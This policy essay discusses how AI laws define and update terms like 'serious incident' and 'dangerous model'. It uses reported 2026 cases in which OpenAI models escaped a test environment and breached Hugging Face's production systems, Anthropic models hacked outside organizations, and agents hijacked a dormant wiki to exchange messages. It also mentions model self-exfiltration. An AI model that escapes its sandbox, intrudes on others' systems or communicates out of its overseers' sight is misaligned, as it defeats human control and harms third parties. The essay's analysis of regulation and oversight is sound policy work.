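The incident that has most tested the Act's wording happened before these powers took effect. On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent of unknown origin had broken into its systems (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). Five days later, OpenAI said the agent was its own. Models it was testing had escaped their test environment and compromised part of Hugging Face's production infrastructure (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). On July 31, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked into three outside organizations during tests (Fortune, 2026).

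Article 55 of the Act requires providers to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". For AI systems, Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Hugging Face intrusion does not obviously fit this definition. Nobody was hurt, and a site for sharing models is probably not critical infrastructure. But a leak of personal data might count as a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, and serious damage to the company's systems might count as harm to property.

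The European Commission's guidelines go further than this definition. Under paragraph 103, the AI Office also expects reports of "serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure", including cyberattacks and the "(self-)exfiltration" of a model's parameters, meaning that someone steals the model or it copies itself to an outside system.

The Commitment 8 report's three methods also help here. The words "related to the model" could mean only attacks on a model, and the mention of its physical infrastructure supports that reading. But the same paragraph bases the wider duty on the provider's obligations both to secure its model and to mitigate systemic risks, and an attack carried out by a model is one of those risks. The purpose of reporting also supports the broader reading, because the AI Office can hardly supervise dangerous models if it hears only about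 attacks on them. On the broader reading, the intrusion was a serious incident. It reached another company's production systems, and Hugging Face considered it grave enough to report to law enforcement.

Under paragraph 103, a model copying its own parameters to an outside server would also be reportable, even if it did no further harm, because the paragraph does not require any. California's law is narrower. There, a harmless escape is usually reportable only if the model also deceived its developer. The EU guidelines are less clear about a model that left its test environment without taking its parameters. Whether that is reportable would depend on whether the breach was "serious".

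### Does the Act reach a model in testing?

An event can meet the definition and still fall outside the law, because Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model is on the market. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the incident is probably exempt from the reporting duty under this exclusion, because the model was unreleased and the test was internal. He calls the gap structural because developers run their most demanding tests before release.

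The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, points out that one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe. The exclusion should not apply to that model. This is probably the simplest argument that the incident had to be reported, although OpenAI could reply that the unreleased model played the larger part in it.

The Commission's public statements differ on whether the Act can apply before a model is released. Its summary of the law, *Scope and objectives*, describes research and development before release as outside the Act. An unnamed Commission official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act could apply once a model escaped and affected the EU market, as Hugging Face has European customers. Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, thought the Act very clearly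 did not apply to development and testing. *彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家* (黃, 2026) reports both the official's and Scannell's views.

Scannell's reading of Article 2(8) is plainer, but the text gives the official's position some support. The article's exclusion does not extend to "testing in real world conditions", which the Act still covers. The drafters had planned trials in mind, so an accidental escape fits the phrase badly. Still, it would be odd if the Act covered a developer that deliberately tested a system on the outside world but not one whose model got there by mistake. Article 55 also requires providers to assess risks that stem from a model's "development", as well as from its sale and use. A court could reconcile the two articles by holding that the exclusion protects the research itself and ends when the effects leave the laboratory. It could equally hold that only legislators can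 narrow an exclusion they wrote.

OpenAI does not seem to have used the exclusion to avoid reporting. Euractiv has reported that the company notified the EU of the intrusion under the AI Act. It also filed a report on an earlier episode, in which its agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to exchange messages, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The takeover happened in the spring, and the Commission would not say when the report arrived. The code gives a provider five days to file a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that its model was involved. Without the dates, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI reported late, discovered the episode late, or changed its mind about whether it was serious.

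### Slow enforcement or careful enforcement

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since OpenAI's disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its models' role | 0 |
| August 2 | The Commission's powers begin | 12 |
| August 24 | First general requests for information | 34 |
| October 9 | Press reports of requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the attacks | 80 |
| November 24 | Replies to a second round of questions arrive | 126 |
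| December 4 | Bloomberg reports that formal investigations are in preparation | 136 |

dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported the October requests, which followed voluntary disclosures that the Commission considered insufficient. In the second round, the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, which ones affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. According to Uuk, it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reports that formal proceedings could open in December or January, but the Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the replies.

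Critics wanted a stronger and faster response. The DIGITAL SME Alliance complained in July that Europe had met the intrusion with "silence". Researchers and campaign groups urged the Commission to use its powers early, and Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind that appeal, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office has 145 staff, of whom 34 work on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has proposed 38 more, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. An open letter that Uuk summarizes argues that the EU needs enough capacity to check providers' claims about computing power and test results, because the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves.

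People also disagree about how to use so few staff. Touzet would concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, interviewed in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (Bertuzzi, 2026), warned against devoting all resources to cyberattacks and loss of control, and said enforcement "should not be headline-driven". American pressure makes the choice harder. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under another law, President Trump threatened that the EU would pay "a very big price".

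The Commission's guidelines had promised a "collaborative, staged, and proportionate approach", and there are good reasons for one. The Commission could not have fined anyone for the events of July when they happened, and EU courts would also expect it to get the facts right and hear the companies before acting. Competition cases can last years, so two rounds of questions in about two months is not slow by comparison. The Commission has also reminded companies of its stronger powers. In September, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and mentioned that the Commission could recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

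These reasons justify patience about penalties, but they are a much weaker justification for the delay in interpreting the law. The Commission has to collect evidence to judge whether OpenAI assessed its risks properly, but whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test is mostly a legal question, and every developer that runs such tests needs the answer now. Küsters proposed using the code or guidance to settle how these incidents should be reported. The Commission could provide guidance by adding a few sentences to paragraph 103, with an example of a released model and one of an unreleased model. Officials may fear prejudging a live case, but they have already given their view to a journalist, anonymously and without fully explaining it.

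Formal investigations might not settle the meaning of "serious incident" either. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment. Such a case would suit the Commission, which could examine what the companies were still doing wrong after August 2 and would not need to prove that anyone reported a serious incident late. The Commission would have to deal with the research exclusion, but it could keep the meaning of "serious incident" as it stood in paragraph 103 in July 2025.

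## Proposals for keeping safety rules current

The Commission could clarify "serious incident" at any time, but its guidelines set no date for doing so. Legislators can avoid this problem by giving an agency both the power to update a term and a deadline for using it. They need to word the law carefully, because small differences can change how an American court treats the same duty.

### One clause in three versions

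Suppose Congress passed this rule: "No developer may release a dangerous model until an independent evaluator has tested it." Congress could then deal with the word "dangerous" in any of these ways.

| Version | Text Congress would add | Who could update it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | "A dangerous model is one whose training used more than 10^26 operations." | Congress, usually after years |
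| Undefined term | None | Congress, once a court had settled the meaning |
| Delegated term | "The Secretary of Commerce shall define 'dangerous model' by regulation. The definition shall cover only models that could substantially help someone kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, or that could escape their developer's control. The Secretary shall review the definition at least once a year, may change it only on new evidence of what models can do, and shall publish reasons for changing or keeping it." | The agency, within about a year if it kept to the schedule |

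Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 proposal for federal law, uses fixed numbers to define which models it covers. It would apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations if the developer earns more than $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development. A judge would have little to interpret. Companies might argue about whether to count some operations, such as those used to generate training data, but most would know whether the law covered them. The financial tests would keep small developers out even after training at that scale becomes cheap. But the dollar amounts will also go out of date as the industry grows, and only Congress could change them.

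The undefined version resembles a definition that AI governance researchers proposed in 2023, quoted in CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier*, which covered models that "could possess dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". Since *Loper Bright*, a judge would settle what such words mean. If the judge decided that "dangerous" meant able to help someone make a weapon, a later model whose main danger was escaping human control might not be covered. A company facing a penalty could also argue that the term was too vague to enforce, though courts strike down laws for vagueness mostly in criminal cases.

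Under the delegated version, the judge would mainly check that the agency had explained its definition and stayed within the limits. Goodwin and Holm found that agencies usually win such cases. The limits also help with a constitutional objection, because Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow when it delegates power. Caputo notes that the Supreme Court declined in 2025 to revive stricter restrictions on delegation.

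As in *Rutherford*, a judge might decide what "dangerous" means before considering the agency's definition. Congress could reduce that risk by using a label with no ordinary meaning, such as "Class 1 model".

An agency that can update a definition can also reverse it after an election. Congress used to protect some agencies from presidential pressure by limiting the president's power to dismiss their heads. The Supreme Court ended those limits on June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, so giving the job to an independent commission would no longer help much. The requirement for new evidence is meant to replace some of that protection by preventing a new administration from loosening the definition just because it dislikes the current one. But new evidence about AI appears every month, and the administration could still choose the evidence that suited it.

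The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* similarly recommends that Britain leave thresholds, evaluation metrics and reporting formats to authorities with enough expertise and money, and keep most of them out of the statute. These resources matter because an agency without staff could miss every annual review.

### Do agencies carry out scheduled reviews?

American agencies have often promised to review their rules regularly and then not done it. In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) looked for programs that did better. A program qualified if the agency had committed in advance to reconsidering a policy from scratch and someone gathered new evidence for the review. McCray et al. call this combination planned adaptation.

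They found 32 federal initiatives for revising rules, mostly on health, safety and the environment. They excluded more than half, which had never been carried out or had changed nothing substantial. Six of those were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm that any had led to a review. Other agencies changed rules without studying their effects, or studied the effects without changing the rules. NHTSA had published a series of reports on how its past safety rules had worked, but its staff knew of no case in which the agency had used them to adjust a rule. Only five programs qualified, covering air pollution, aviation, medicines, human nutrition and animal nutrition.

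The air pollution program most closely resembles the delegated clause. In 1977, Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to review its health standards for six common pollutants every five years. Agency scientists summarize the research on a pollutant, outside specialists check the summary, and policy officials then consider whether to change the standard. The agency has missed the deadlines and started several reviews only after lawsuits led to court orders. Still, by 2010 it had completed reviews for all six pollutants and changed many of the standards, tightening some and loosening others.

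The reviews also changed what the agency measures. It first regulated all airborne particles together, then particles smaller than 10 micrometers, and later those smaller than 2.5, as research showed that small particles did the most harm. AI regulators may need to make a similar change. If training compute stops being a useful guide to danger, adjusting the 10^25 or 10^26 threshold will not fix the rule, and someone will have to choose a different measure.

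This record supports putting a deadline in the statute and letting outsiders sue to enforce it, but it doesn't show that an agency could keep to a yearly schedule. The survey ends in 2010, and the more recent revision of the fine-particle standard took three years. Even a yearly review that finished on time would be slow for AI, because time horizons grow about tenfold in a year at the latest pace. The agency would also need to act between reviews.

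McCray and colleagues found that no agency had enthusiastically promoted planned adaptation, and that where it existed, outsiders had imposed it. Some officials said they could not afford to reopen old rules. Agencies may also worry that changing their minds makes them look weak, and that companies will resist a rule that might soon be relaxed. The researchers speculate that companies prefer a poor but stable rule to one that keeps changing, while campaign groups fear that companies will outspend them every time a rule is reopened.

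The best argument against yearly reviews of AI rules is that a large developer can send lawyers and engineers every year, while a small campaign group may manage it only once. All five programs partly address this by separating the people who assess the evidence from those who change the rule. For the clause on dangerous models, an independent panel could report each year on what models can do, much as the EU's scientific panel advises the AI Office. The agency would then decide whether to change the definition. Lobbyists could still influence that decision, but the panel's published report would make it harder for the agency to ignore inconvenient evidence.

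Aviation updates its safety rules in response to incidents rather than on a fixed schedule. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates every civil aviation accident, studies near misses, and sends recommendations to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aircraft. Congress made the board independent in 1975, after cargo doors had failed in flight on some DC-10 aircraft and critics accused the FAA, the manufacturer and the White House of resisting the board's recommendations. McCray and colleagues cite a finding that authorities had adopted more than 80% of the board's recommendations, which numbered well over 10,000 across all forms of transport.

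A standing incident investigator would probably suit AI better than yearly reviews alone. With staff ready, it could have examined the Hugging Face intrusion in July 2026 and recommended a clearer definition of "serious incident" within weeks. It would need a legal right to the developer's records, because an AI incident leaves no physical wreckage for outsiders to inspect. The regulator would also have to reply by a fixed date, or the recommendation could go unanswered.

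### Starting with principles

The delegated clause depends on an agency knowing enough to write a useful definition. Schuett and colleagues doubt that agencies know enough yet about much of AI safety. They examined nine safety practices from a British government paper and asked how detailed the requirements for each should be and who should supply the details.

The paper recommends different levels of detail for different safety practices. Regulators can already specify what developers must report, since they know roughly what to ask for and companies may have reasons to withhold it. Requirements to test for dangerous capabilities should stay general for now, even in technical standards, because testing methods are immature. Finding out what a model can do may also take special prompts, tools or further training that its developer understands best. The paper also proposes requiring companies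 to have safety frameworks but letting them set their own thresholds.

Schuett and colleagues decide who should fill in the details by asking who has the expertise, who can update a requirement easily, whose incentives match the public interest, and whether anyone can oversee that body or take the job back. Companies have the expertise and can act quickly, but their incentives match the public interest least. Regulators have better incentives but less expertise. Standards bodies can be slow, and industry may dominate them. They would therefore let companies work out most of the details at first, but only under close supervision.

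California adopted only the first half of this plan, because SB 53 gives no one general power to make a developer improve its framework. Schuett and colleagues think supervisors need that power, along with investigative powers and enough expertise to judge whether a safety case is convincing. In the United States, Congress would have to expressly give supervisors that discretion.

American nuclear regulation moved in the opposite direction, starting with detailed rules for power plants and shifting towards principles from the 1990s. By then, the rules had failed to prevent the Three Mile Island accident and still seemed too burdensome. The military had developed the technology first, so the government initially knew more about it than industry did and could write detailed rules early. AI regulators start with less knowledge than the companies, which supports the paper's advice. The nuclear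 case also suggests that better knowledge doesn't always lead to more detailed rules.

The main problem with starting from principles is that it takes time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had argued that transparency laws like SB 53 should come first and supply the evidence for stricter ones, but he also thought that powerful AI might be only a year or two away. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* called a step-by-step approach "dangerously naive" on that timeline. The same objection applies to any plan that waits for regulators to build up expertise. By June 2026, Anthropic had accepted that transparency was no longer enough and wanted governments to be able to block dangerous releases.

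### Amodei's outline for frontier AI law

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) went further in November with an early outline of federal legislation. Much of that legislation would provide the supervision that Schuett and colleagues wanted. The details below come from *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026).

| | Schuett and colleagues | Amodei's outline |
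|---|---|---|
| Information | Reporting duties, investigative powers and perhaps a safety case before release | A risk assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using it internally; disclosure of serious incidents |
| Outside testing | Independent evaluators and auditors | Mandatory testing by government agencies or organizations they license |
| People inside the company | Perhaps regulators based in its offices | Evaluators with "roughly employee-like access" |
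| Power to intervene | Correct inadequate practices | Block releases, and internal training or use |
| Pace of AI progress | A cap on training compute, but only as part of a stricter alternative | A possible waiting period before a much more capable model helps build later ones; limits on progress across the industry |

The outline would apply to models that companies use internally but never release, which the EU's rules may not cover. The government could block a model that presented "an unacceptable risk to the public", using a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. A court would probably accept that "unacceptable" leaves the agency some discretion. Congress could make the power easier to defend by limiting it to particular dangers, as Anthropic's June proposal would by naming biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research.

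The effect of a slow agency would also depend on whether developers can release models while it decides. If they need approval first, the delay holds up their products, but if they can release unless the agency objects, the public is exposed in the meantime. An agency that took six months to interpret "unacceptable" could halt releases across the industry under the first rule and have almost no effect under the second. A compromise would be to block release for a fixed period, which the agency could extend only by publishing its reasons.

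Anthropic has started to follow some of these principles voluntarily. It waits 14 days after training a model before letting it do research to improve future models. It also delayed training its next model from November to January to work on security and alignment.

Critics have questioned whether a company should shape rules for its own industry. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected in September to an earlier version of the plan, noting that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares. Rules that slowed everyone might help it stay ahead. Amodei answered in November that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", and the outline gives the final decision to government.

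A company that writes the first draft can still influence which parts are precise and which are vague. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) made this complaint about a rival proposal from OpenAI, which described how federal law would override state law in much more detail than the thresholds, measurement methods and assessors the system would need. Legislators who start from a company's draft should probably write those parts themselves.

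Congress may not act soon. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027 and want to regulate AI, but one policy scholar told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything they passed.

### AI systems as interpreters

Regulators could work faster if AI systems helped them interpret rules. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, tested how consistently language models do this. They adapted 56 rules from the "constitution" that Anthropic wrote to guide its Claude models. Five openly available models then judged whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half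 of the conversations, and for two of those rules, this happened in more than 85%.

To measure how badly the models disagreed, the researchers used entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of interpreters that gave each answer. With five models, H is 0 if they all agree, about 0.72 if they split four to one, and about 0.97 if they split three to two.

The researchers tried two ways to reduce disagreement. They first told all five models to use the same method of interpretation, such as reading a rule narrowly or reading it in light of its purpose. They tested 12 methods, modelled on those judges use, on the five most disputed rules. For all five rules, the models disagreed the most, or nearly the most, when they were given no method, but the method that reduced disagreement most varied from rule to rule.

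In a separate experiment, an AI system reworded five rules, and one model then applied each version using all 12 methods. Disagreement fell sharply, as these three examples show.

| Original rule for responses | Revised rule | Average entropy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimize overall threats to humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity | 0.413 | 0.033 |
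| Respect everyone's privacy, property rights and so on | Do not infringe upon them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |

Seven people checked the revisions, and most saw no substantial change in meaning. But the last revision does seem to weaken the rule. A response that never mentioned torture would satisfy the new wording but might break the old one. Some of the improvement may have come from the weaker requirement.

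Regulators could use this method to test a definition before publishing it. An agency could describe a hundred possible incidents, including one in which a model escapes and harms nobody, and ask several AI systems which incidents count as "serious" under the draft. Where the systems disagreed, officials would decide what result they wanted and rewrite the text. The process might take days. It would probably have exposed the ambiguity in the Commission's phrase "related to the model" before companies had to apply it.

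The experiment gives much less support for letting AI systems decide what a law means. He et al. acknowledge that consistent judgments may differ from what the rule's author intended. Their five models came from only three developers and could make the same mistakes. Legislators sometimes choose a flexible word on purpose, and an agency that rewrote it until every model gave the same interpretation could remove the flexibility they wanted. In a real dispute, the parties would contest the facts, and companies would learn which arguments change a particular model's judgments.

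In *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, Caputo (2025) suggests applying the conditions that American law places on agencies to any AI system an agency uses to propose interpretations. The system would need a limited task and a clear principle to follow. It would have to consider the evidence, respond to public comments and give its real reasons. People might keep some decisions for themselves, including those on critical risk thresholds. In one example, an AI system does the technical work on a threshold for thorough safety evaluations and proposes a figure, which an accountable person accepts or rejects.

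Giving real reasons may be the hardest of these conditions to meet, because a model can write a plausible explanation that doesn't reflect how it reached its answer. Caputo hopes that research into how models work internally could eventually make them easier to check than human officials. Until then, approval is a meaningful check only if the person giving it has enough time and expertise to reject the proposal.

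Agencies already use AI widely. Caputo's 2026 article cites a federal inventory of 3,611 uses, 445 of them "high-impact", though the inventory covers tasks of every kind. Caputo proposes that agencies document and test the systems they use, and that judges defer to an agency only if it has audited its system properly. The article also proposes a test for when updating an AI system amounts to amending the rule it applies.

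That test is needed because He and colleagues found that the five models differed in how broadly they read the same rules. An agency that replaced its system could therefore change what a regulation meant in practice without any official deciding to change it. But if every new model required a public consultation, the agency would lose much of the speed it hoped to gain. It could instead run the old and new systems on the same past cases and consult the public only if the answers differed in ways that mattered.

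The agency might also have to buy the system from a company it regulates. If it used Claude to help define "dangerous model", Anthropic's product would influence how strictly the government regulates Anthropic. Using models from several developers, including open ones that the agency can run itself, would reduce this conflict of interest but probably not remove it.
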